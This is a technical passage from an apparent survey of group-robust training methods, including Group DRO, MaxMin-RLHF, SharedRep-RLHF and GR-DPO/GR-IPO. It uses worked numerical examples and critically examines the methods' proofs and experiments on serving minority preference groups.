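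For their second experiment, they trained simple autocomplete models on 366,361 tweets, some in African American English and some in Standard American English, with the African American share ranging from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects using one of the models. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate how user numbers would change over time. For African American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

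These results are encouraging but indirect. The researchers assigned the dialects to the workers, so "African American English users" here means people who retyped tweets in that dialect, not people who speak it. The departures from the service were simulated. And under DRO, satisfaction was higher for the minority dialect than for the majority one, which the method doesn't aim for. Hashimoto and colleagues think users valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss and the users' satisfaction didn't quite measure the same thing.

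A more basic problem is that the ball protects whichever examples have high losses, whether or not they belong to any group of people. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that outliers planted by an attacker can look just like a minority. They also warn that the method is unsuitable for decisions such as loans or admissions, where the groups it protects may not be those that have suffered discrimination. The Law School results from the previous section seem to illustrate the basic problem. If the ball is large enough to contain a distribution made up only of the students for whom the model is wrong, any confident prediction risks a high loss, and the safest model predicts 0.5 for everyone.

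### When the developer knows the groups

*Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) considers mixtures of known groups in federated learning, where many phones or other devices (the clients) train a shared model while their data stay on the device. Standard methods weight each client by the number of examples it supplies. That number depends on things like whether the phone is charging or online, so the training mixture may be quite unlike the population that uses the model. Mohri and colleagues therefore train for the worst mixture of the clients' distributions, or of clusters of clients if there are very many. They call the resulting property "good-intent fairness".

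They also prove that more data can't make up for the wrong mixture. Their example has a single input and two clients with equal amounts of data. Client 1's label is always 1, and client 2's label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pooled model gives label 1 a probability of 0.75, so the clients' losses are 0.29 and 0.84. The minimax model gives label 1 a probability of 0.5, so both losses are 0.69. The pooled model's worst loss is about 0.14 higher, even with unlimited data.

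But in that example, client 1's loss more than doubles, while predictions for client 2, whose labels are random, are no better than chance. For this reason, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, object to comparing groups by their raw losses. They subtract from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest loss that group could have had.

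### Group DRO and large networks

Sagawa and colleagues applied Group DRO to large neural networks, in tasks where a shortcut works for most examples and fails for a few. They combined the correct label with the misleading feature to define the groups:

- Waterbirds: 4,795 training photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 photographs.
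- CelebA: 162,770 celebrity photographs, in which the model predicts whether the hair is blond or dark. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387.
- MultiNLI: 206,175 pairs of sentences, in which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction in these data. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs with such a word where the first sentence does imply the second.

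These groups are sets of examples, not sets of people with interests. Higher accuracy on blond men means the model relies less on gender to predict hair colour, which is useful but doesn't obviously benefit blond men.

The table gives the accuracy on the worst group in the test data, in percent.

| Regularization | Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
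| | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Average loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, Group DRO barely helped on CelebA and MultiNLI because the networks fitted nearly every training example, even in the smallest groups. When every group's training loss is close to zero, a model that minimizes the average loss already minimizes the maximum. Zietlow and colleagues later identified the same problem with fairness penalties. Sagawa and colleagues say Group DRO also barely helped on Waterbirds, but their own figures show a gain of 17 points there.

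Regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, changes this. Sagawa and colleagues either penalized large weights, at 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, or stopped training early. The network could then no longer fit every example, and training on the average loss produced a poor fit on the smallest groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% even in the training data. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%, and most of that carried over to the test data. With early stopping, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points. On MultiNLI, the stronger penalty didn't help and only early stopping worked.

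A reward model might have the same problem. If annotators judge each pair of responses only once, a large enough network could memorize every choice, and no group would then have a high training loss. The network can't fit both answers when two groups give opposite answers about the same pair, because its input doesn't include who is answering.

Small groups still had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty, the gap in Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before selecting the group with the highest loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the group of 56 photographs gets an extra 0.27, and a group of 3,500 would get 0.03. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to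 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The gain on CelebA was about one point.

A simpler approach is to give every group equal total weight throughout training. After a wider search over settings, this reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 83.3% in CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal weights gave 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training at 66.4% and much worse than Group DRO at 77.7%. A group's size is a poor guide to how much weight it needs, because some small groups are easy to fit. Even with convex losses, finding the right weights requires solving the minimax problem, and for neural networks the right fixed weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which the minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.

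### Updating the group weights

Group DRO therefore adjusts the weights during training, alternating between weights and model as in the repeated game of Diana and colleagues. If group $g$ has weight $q_g$ and loss $L_g$, and $\eta_q$ is a step size, the weight update is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h}}$$

Take three groups with equal weights, losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and a step size of 1.

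| Group | Loss $L_g$ | Old weight | $e^{L_g}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.28 |

The model then takes a gradient step on $0.41 L_1 + 0.31 L_2 + 0.28 L_3$. If the losses didn't change, a second update would give weights of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22, and after ten updates the first group would have 94% of the weight. In practice the first group's loss should fall as its weight rises, and another group may then get the largest weight.

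Only the differences between the losses affect the new weights. Adding 1 to all three losses would leave the new weights the same, but adding 1 to only one group's loss would raise that group's weight considerably.

The step size controls how quickly the weights react. With a step size of 5, the first update would give the first group 74% of the weight. A very large step size amounts to training on whichever group is currently worst, which is close to what an earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues (2019) did. Sagawa and colleagues found that algorithm unstable in some settings, and give this as their reason for updating the weights gradually. Their algorithm draws one example at a time from a random group, uses its loss to update that group's weight, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

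For convex losses, they prove that the average of the models from each training step approaches the minimax solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Ignoring logarithms, the number of steps their bound requires grows with the square of the number of groups. Soma and colleagues reduced this to linear growth and proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm draws groups according to the current weights instead of uniformly, so it uses more examples from the groups on which the model does badly. They also suggest capping each group's weight so that a few outlier groups can't dominate training. Neither proof covers neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

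### Uncertainty within the groups

Group DRO protects against changes in the groups' shares, but it assumes that the training examples from each group represent that group accurately, which is doubtful when there are few examples. If several groups have the same true loss, sampling noise alone will give one of them the highest training loss, and the method will give that group extra weight. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) proves that the gap between training and test loss for the worst group can't be larger than the largest such gap for any one group. This is some reassurance, but the largest gap will often belong to a small group.

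Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty set. They allow each group's distribution to vary within a ball around its data, and protect against every mixture of the groups. Before each weight update, their algorithm moves each training example slightly in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty on the distance moved. It then compares the groups by these worst-case losses.

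They tested this on census data, using a model to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year, with six groups defined by race and income. The training data, unlike the test data, had equal numbers of people at each level of education. Accuracy on the worst group, averaged over ten runs, was 0.08 with ordinary training, 0.03 with a single ball around all the data, 0.56 with Group DRO and 0.61 with their method. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing the groups. The extra 0.05 from the balls is about as large as the spread between runs, so it isn't convincing on its own. The advantage was clearer when they varied the education levels in the test data. Their method stayed between 0.60 and 0.63, while Group DRO reached about 0.40 to 0.45.

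The general idea is somewhat older than Konti and colleagues suggest. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing how models cope with changes in the source of their data, includes a 2021 method that adjusts the weights of individual examples within each group. That method can only reweight the examples it has, whereas Konti and colleagues also consider examples slightly different from any in the data. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) brings the combination back to federated learning, treating both the clients' shares and their distributions as unknown.

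These extensions still require a label for the group each example came from. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists this as a drawback of Group DRO, which, unlike some competing methods, needs group labels for all the training and validation data. Group labels can also be sensitive information about the people in the data, and *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adapts worst-group training to privacy limits.

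## One reward model per group: MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF adds worst-group training to standard RLHF. Group DRO compares groups by the model's loss on their data, whereas MaxMin-RLHF compares them by the reward each group gets from the policy's responses, so it needs a separate reward function for each group. It first fits these functions, then trains one policy to raise whichever group's average reward is currently lowest.

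### Clustering the annotators

Preference datasets often record who made each comparison but not which group that person belongs to, so Chakraborty and colleagues learn the groups and the reward models together. They use expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some data is missing, in this case group membership. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and alternates between two steps.

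1. Assign each annotator $h$ to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable. If $\mathcal{D}_h$ is the set of comparisons that $h$ made, the assigned group is

$$u(h) = \arg\max_{u} \prod_{(y_w,\, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}_h} \sigma\big(r_u(y_w) - r_u(y_l)\big)$$

2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from the annotators assigned to it, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

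Suppose an annotator has made three comparisons. The first reward model gives her choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.224 and 0.162, so she joins the first group, although the second model predicted her last choice much better. All three of her comparisons then help refit the first model. This version of EM assigns each person to a single group, whereas textbook EM would split her between the groups in proportion to the two products.

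The two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. The starting models have to differ, since two identical ones would predict every annotator's preferences equally well. The resulting clusters may not correspond to real groups of people.

### Training for the lowest reward

The second stage starts from the reference model and repeats a loop. The developer generates responses with the current policy, scores them with every group's reward model, and finds the group with the lowest average. Then the developer updates the policy to raise that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group has the lowest average. For the update, Chakraborty and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

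In the earlier 80/20 example, with rewards of 1.1 and −1.1, a policy that produces response A 74% of the time gives the majority an average reward of 0.53 and the minority −0.53. The first updates therefore favor the minority and make A less frequent. Once A falls below 50%, the majority has the lower reward and the updates reverse. If the steps are small, the policy stays close to an even split.

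Updating for one group at a time resembles the early worst-group algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. *APPA* (2026), a method for federated training, instead gives every group a positive weight in each update, with larger weights for groups whose past rewards were low. A group's weight falls as its rewards improve.

### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the extra reward models with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. It concerns how much a group loses when the developer trains on pooled comparisons instead of training for that group alone. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s expected reward from a policy, minus the KL penalty. If $\pi_u$ is the best policy for the group and $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ is the policy trained on the pooled reward, the alignment gap is

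$$\text{Gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{pool}})$$

The theorem gives a lower bound on this gap in terms of the group's share of the comparisons, $\eta_u$, and its distinctness, $\epsilon$. Distinctness depends on the total variation distance between two groups' preferences, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between their probabilities of preferring the first. Choose some other group $j$ for comparison. Then $\epsilon$ is how much farther $u$ is from $j$ than any of the remaining groups are:

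$$\epsilon = \text{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \max_{k \neq u} \text{TV}(p_k, p_j)$$

If $\epsilon$ is positive, the theorem states that

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\, \beta^2 L} \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{D^2}$$

The guaranteed gap is larger for a more distinct group and smaller for a group with a larger share of the data. The other symbols are constants. $\beta$ is the KL weight, and $D$ limits the size of the features the reward model uses to compute its score. $\lambda$ is smallest when some features nearly duplicate others, and $L$ depends on the probability of the policy's least likely response.

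The proof first shows that the pooled preferences differ from the group's own by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. In the 80/20 example the two groups' probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so $\epsilon$ is 0.8. For the minority, $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is exactly the distance between the pooled probability of 0.74 and the minority's 0.10. For the majority it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the distance between 0.74 and 0.90. Lemma 1 turns this difference in preferences into a difference between reward models. If $\phi$ and $\phi_u$ are the parameters of the pooled reward model and the group's own, then

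$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Different parameters imply different rewards, different rewards imply different policies, and any policy other than the group's best one gives it less.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in the proof of Lemma 1, and Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for pointing it out. The corrected argument seems sound. The pooled preferences are a mixture, so their distance from group $j$ is at most the weighted average of all the groups' distances from $j$. If $u$ is farther from $j$ than every other group is, the pool must be closer to $j$ than $u$ is, and therefore some distance from $u$.

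The step from the lemma to the theorem still contains a slip. It squares the distance between the parameters, but the published bound leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ unsquared. This quantity is below 1, so the proof supports a weaker bound than the theorem states, with 0.41 in place of the minority's 0.64. $L$ should be squared too. Neither correction changes the direction of the result, but the size of the bound was never very informative. $L$ is one divided by the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response. A particular paragraph of text might have a probability of $10^{-50}$, so the guaranteed gap is practically zero for a real language model.

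The bound also depends less on group size than one might expect. The factor $1-\eta_u$ rises only from 0.5 for a group that supplies half the data to 0.99 for a group that supplies 1%. The "minority" in the proof is the group with the most unusual preferences, regardless of its size. With two groups, the theorem applies to the majority too.

### What the theorem rules out

A positive gap is not peculiar to pooled training. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be best for both, and the max-min policy is no exception. In the 80/20 example, with equal reference probabilities and a KL weight of 1, one can calculate the gaps exactly:

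| Policy | How often it produces A | Majority's gap | Minority's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled comparisons | 74% | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Max-min | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Trained for the minority alone | 10% | 1.76 | 0 |

The max-min policy more than halves the minority's gap but makes the majority's gap five times as large. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound for pooled training but no upper bound for their own method, so the theorem alone doesn't show that max-min training leaves the minority with a smaller gap.

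The theorem doesn't single out the use of one reward function either. By the argument behind DPO, every policy is the best policy for some reward function, so a developer with the right one could reach the max-min policy by ordinary RLHF. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, show what that reward function looks like. As in Group DRO, picking the worst group for a given policy is the same as picking the worst weighted average. A standard theorem then allows them to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum:

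$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\} = \min_{w} \max_{\pi} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_u w_u r_u\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

The weights $w_u$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. For any fixed weights, the problem inside the minimum on the right is ordinary RLHF with the single reward $\sum_u w_u r_u$. At the minimizing weights, its solution is the max-min policy. In the 80/20 example, each group gets a weight of one half and the two reward functions cancel, so the policy stays at the reference model's even split.

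The theorem therefore counts against letting each group's share of the data decide how much it influences the reward, which is still a real objection to pooled training. Fitting several reward models also still makes sense, because the right weights depend on what each group wants, and a pooled model has already mixed the groups' preferences together.

Xiong and Singh (2025) write in *Projection Optimization* that a weighted average of rewards rules out policies that favour the worst-served objective. This is true of weights fixed in advance, but their own algorithm handles max-min as a limiting case by solving a series of weighted-average problems, changing the weights each time.

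Wang and colleagues use the result to avoid reinforcement learning at this stage altogether. The best policy for a weighted average of rewards is a weighted geometric average of the policies trained for each reward alone, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(y) \propto \prod_u \pi_u(y)^{w_u}$$

If the majority's policy produces A 90% of the time and the minority's 10%, equal weights give both responses $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, which rescales to 50% each. The developer can train the separate policies with DPO and then search only for the weights. But all the policies must be in memory at once.

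### The experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on the film-review experiment with GPT-2, in which ordinary RLHF had neglected the minority's preference for short reviews. A sentiment classifier determined the majority's choices, and the minority's depended only on length. With max-min training, the reviews were both positive and short. This shows that the algorithm can find a compromise that pooled training misses, although the two groups' preferences were easy to reconcile. They got a similar result in a small navigation task, where a vehicle delivering goods to two groups took a route that served both.

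The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators, following a one-sentence instruction for each group. There were three pairs of groups:

- P1: answers that a child in elementary school could easily understand (A), or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand (B).
- P2: concise answers (A), or very informative ones that leave out no background (B).
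- P3: friendly, funny answers (A), or unfriendly ones (B).

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. In all three pairs, EM sorted every user into the correct group by the fourth iteration. This is reassuring, although users who follow opposite instructions must be among the easiest to separate.

For comparison, the researchers trained single-reward models on mixtures in which group A outnumbered group B by up to ten to one. The accuracy figures given earlier come from the P1 mixtures, where the reward model did worse than chance for the minority at every unequal ratio. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with the original Tulu2-7B's, judging by each group's preference. The table gives the win rates in percent.

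| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the ten-to-one mixture. Compared with the balanced mixture, it raised group B's win rate by 8 points on P1, 2 on P2 and 3 on P3.

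The balanced mixture is the fairer comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues report one max-min model for each pair, and they appear to have trained its reward models on 30 users from each group. The ten-to-one model differed from the max-min model in both its training method and its amount of minority data. A developer who knew the groups could correct the data imbalance by reweighting the comparisons, and the balanced row gives a rough idea of how much that would help.

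The evaluation used only 50 prompts. If each win rate comes from 50 independent comparisons, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, and that of the difference between two such rates is about 10. Testing both models on the same prompts probably reduces the latter somewhat, but none of the three margins over the balanced mixture is convincing by itself. The evidence that skewed data hurt the minority is stronger, because the minority did worse at ten to one than at one to one in all three pairs.

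The win rates are also surprisingly high for groups with opposite wishes. If two groups want exact opposites and the judge considers only what each group asked for, an answer that wins for one group loses for the other, so the two win rates should add up to about 100. At ten to one, the sum is within a point of 100, but it is about 108 for the balanced mixture and between 110 and 118 for MaxMin-RLHF. An answer can't be both friendly and unfriendly, so the judge must also have been rewarding something else, perhaps clarity or accuracy, which either group would like.

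MaxMin-RLHF beat the balanced mixture for all six groups. If its main effect were to move the policy from one group's wishes toward the other's, one would expect some groups to do worse. One possible explanation is that opposed comparisons partly cancel in a pooled reward model, leaving it with a weaker signal about everything else. The experiment doesn't test this, and with so few prompts the pattern could also be due to chance.

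GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the results, with no human annotators involved, so a high win rate means that the model's responses fit GPT-4's interpretation of a one-sentence instruction.

### When the worst-off group is small

The max-min objective ignores how many people are in each group, but a reward model for a small group still has to learn from that group's comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data fell. The minority did roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%, as in the original experiment.

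For reward models that are linear in their features, a known bound on the estimation error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, this bound is ten times as large as it would be with the whole dataset. So although the max-min objective does not weight groups by their share of the data, that share still affects the result through the quality of each group's reward model.

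Mukherjee and colleagues try to solve this by having the groups' reward models share a layer. The shared layer represents a few traits, such as brevity or correctness, and each group's reward is a weighted mixture of them. Comparisons from all groups help train the shared layer, so a group's own comparisons are needed mainly to learn its weights. Policy training still uses the max-min objective.

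They compared the two designs on two tasks with simulated groups. In the first, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a majority that wanted short ones and a minority that wanted positive ones and cared somewhat about length. In the second, a small mathematics model solved school problems from the GSM8K dataset. The majority mostly wanted brief answers, the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step ones, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table gives the minority's average score under its true preferences. The last row shows max-min training with the true rewards, and therefore no estimation error.

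| Minority's share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

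Max-min training with accurate rewards served the minority much better than either design, so most of the shortfall comes from the reward models rather than the objective. The shared layer helped most when the minority was very small. On the mathematics task, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% or more, perhaps because a few shared traits can't describe everything a group wants. The researchers designed both tasks so that the groups had something in common, which suits their method. Groups with opposed preferences, like those in the Tulu2 experiment, might gain less from it.

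Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the original method had no guarantee about how much data it needs, and they prove one for their own version. The developer needs enough comparisons to estimate the rewards, as in ordinary RLHF, and enough to identify the worst-off group correctly. The second number grows roughly as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly that group differs from the others, so halving $\Delta$ multiplies that number by about 16. The bound gives a sufficient amount of data, so a developer may often need less.

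### Other tests of the method

Wang and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on a harder problem than film reviews. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, to be helpful, harmless and humorous, with one reward model for each objective. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then compared its answers with those of the reference model. MaxMin-RLHF's lowest win rate across the three objectives was 44.6% with a KL weight of 0.1 and 46.1% with a weight of 0.5. Both are below half, so the trained model did worse than the reference model on its worst objective. With the same two KL weights, the lowest win rates were 44.8% and 50.0% for an equal-weight combination of three separately trained models, and 46.3% and 53.1% for Wang and colleagues' own method.

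These results come from the developers of a rival method, and the three objectives are qualities of an answer rather than groups of people. The max-min model also relied on publicly available reward models, which may have measured something different from what the judges rewarded. But many real uses of the method would have this last problem too. Raising the lowest estimated reward helps the worst-off group only if the estimate reflects what that group wants.

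*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) gives some further support for fitting separate reward models. The study simulated 60 annotators in three equal groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of their choices correctly, and one model per cluster predicted 67.9%. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 40.3% to 73.1%, although the clusters matched the true groups only moderately well. The dataset had just 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and the single model was a weak baseline because it did worse than random guessing. The study didn't train a policy, so it didn't test the max-min step.

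## Reweighting groups during direct preference training: Group Robust Preference Optimization

MaxMin-RLHF needs a good reward model for every group, which is hard to get for small groups. Group Robust Preference Optimization doesn't use reward models. Ramesh and colleagues instead apply Group DRO to the DPO loss. The developer has to know the groups in advance. Each group's name goes into the prompt, which changes what worst-group training can achieve.

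### Putting the DPO loss inside Group DRO

Suppose every comparison comes with a group label $g$. Ramesh and colleagues attach the label to the prompt $x$, as a number or a description in words, and write the result as $x_g$. The Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model on the group's comparisons $\mathcal{D}_g$ is then

$$L_g(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x_g, y_w) - r(x_g, y_l)\big)\big]$$

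Group DRO looks for the reward function that minimizes the largest of these losses. As in DPO, replace the reward with $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, which cancels. Define

$$h_\pi = \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_g)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_g)}$$

which measures how much further the policy has moved toward the chosen response than toward the rejected one. The objective becomes

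$$\min_\pi \max_g \; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\big[\ln \sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big]$$

When GR-DPO training starts from the reference model, $h_\pi$ is zero for every pair, so every group has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The groups' losses diverge only as the policy learns some groups' choices faster than others'.

### The algorithm

As in Group DRO, the maximum over groups equals a maximum over weights $\alpha_g$ that sum to 1, so training alternates between the weights and the policy. Let $N_g$ be the number of comparisons from group $g$ and $N$ the total. Each round has four steps:

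1. Draw a group with probability $N_g/N$, then draw one of its comparisons. This amounts to drawing a comparison at random from the whole dataset.
2. Compute the policy's loss $\ell$ on that comparison and raise the group's weight:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta_\alpha \frac{N}{N_g}\, \ell\right)$$

3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the policy's parameters $\theta$ using the new weight, and if they leave the permitted range, move them back to the nearest point inside it:

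$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \frac{N}{N_g}\, \alpha_g \nabla_\theta \ell$$

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. For example, two groups might have 80 and 20 comparisons and equal weights, with a step size $\eta_\alpha$ of 0.1. If the algorithm draws a comparison from the small group and the loss is 0.9, that group's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.61. The same loss on a comparison from the large group would raise the large group's weight only to 0.53. But the algorithm draws from the large group four times as often, so when the losses are equal the two effects balance on average. A group's weight therefore depends on its total corrected loss so far relative to the other groups', and a group with high losses early on keeps some extra weight for a while after its losses fall to the level of the others'.

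For a single comparison, the policy step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\alpha_g\, \beta\, \sigma(-\beta h_\pi)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_w \mid x_g) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_l \mid x_g)\big]$$

leaving out the size correction. The bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)$ makes the step larger when the policy gets the pair wrong: it is 0.88 when $\beta h_\pi$ is −2 and 0.12 when it is 2. Ordinary DPO has both of these parts, and GR-DPO adds only $\alpha_g$ and the correction for size.

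The paper's description of the algorithm gives the loss as $\ln \sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, without the minus sign that appears in the objective and the proofs. An implementation that followed this description literally would move weight away from badly served groups and train the policy to prefer the rejected responses.

Sagawa and colleagues drew each group equally often, which makes the size correction unnecessary. Ramesh and colleagues also analyze that version, and its guarantee is at least as good. Their bound requires a number of steps proportional to $N/\min_g N_g$ for the algorithm above and to the number of groups $K$ for equal draws. The two quantities are equal when all groups are the same size. Otherwise the first is larger, because a small group is drawn rarely and causes a large update when it is. Ramesh and colleagues still chose to draw in proportion to size because they found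 it the most numerically stable option.

### GR-IPO: a squared loss

Most preference datasets contain one judgement per pair of responses, so the recorded preference is always 100% to 0%. The DPO loss keeps falling as $h_\pi$ grows, and the policy that fits such data best gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the KL weight $\beta$. Azar and colleagues (2024) proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to prevent this. It sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for $h_\pi$ and penalizes the squared distance from it. GR-IPO applies the same penalty group by group:

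$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\left[\left(h_\pi - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

For some simple policies there is no need for gradient steps. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and the trained policy is log-linear, meaning that $\pi(y \mid x_g) \propto e^{\theta^\top \phi(x_g, y)}$ for some fixed features $\phi$. Then $h_\pi$ is just $\theta$ times the difference between the two responses' features, and for given group weights the best $\theta$ is the solution of a weighted linear regression:

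$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W \mathbf{1}$$

Each row of $S$ contains the feature difference for one comparison, and the diagonal matrix $W$ weights that comparison by $\alpha_g/N_g$. The algorithm alternates between solving this problem and updating the group weights.

Suppose, for example, that there is one feature and $\beta = 0.5$, so the target for $h_\pi$ is 1. The chosen response's feature value is always 1 higher than the rejected one's in group 1's comparisons, but only 0.5 higher in group 2's, so group 2's responses are harder to tell apart. With equal weights, $\hat\theta$ is 1.2, and the loss is 0.04 for group 1 and 0.16 for group 2. The minimax solution gives group 2 two thirds of the weight, which raises $\hat\theta$ to 1.33 and makes both losses 0.11.

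Both groups in this example want more of the feature, and the policy ranks every pair correctly before and after the reweighting. Group 2 starts with the higher loss only because its comparisons are closer. Group 1 gives up little when its loss then rises, because the policy has overshot the target and become too confident about what group 1 likes.

### What the convergence result covers

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate as in Group DRO. The proof assumes that the loss is nonnegative, bounded and convex in the parameters and doesn't change too steeply, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex set. The result applies to the parameters averaged over all $T$ steps, but the algorithm returns those from the last step.

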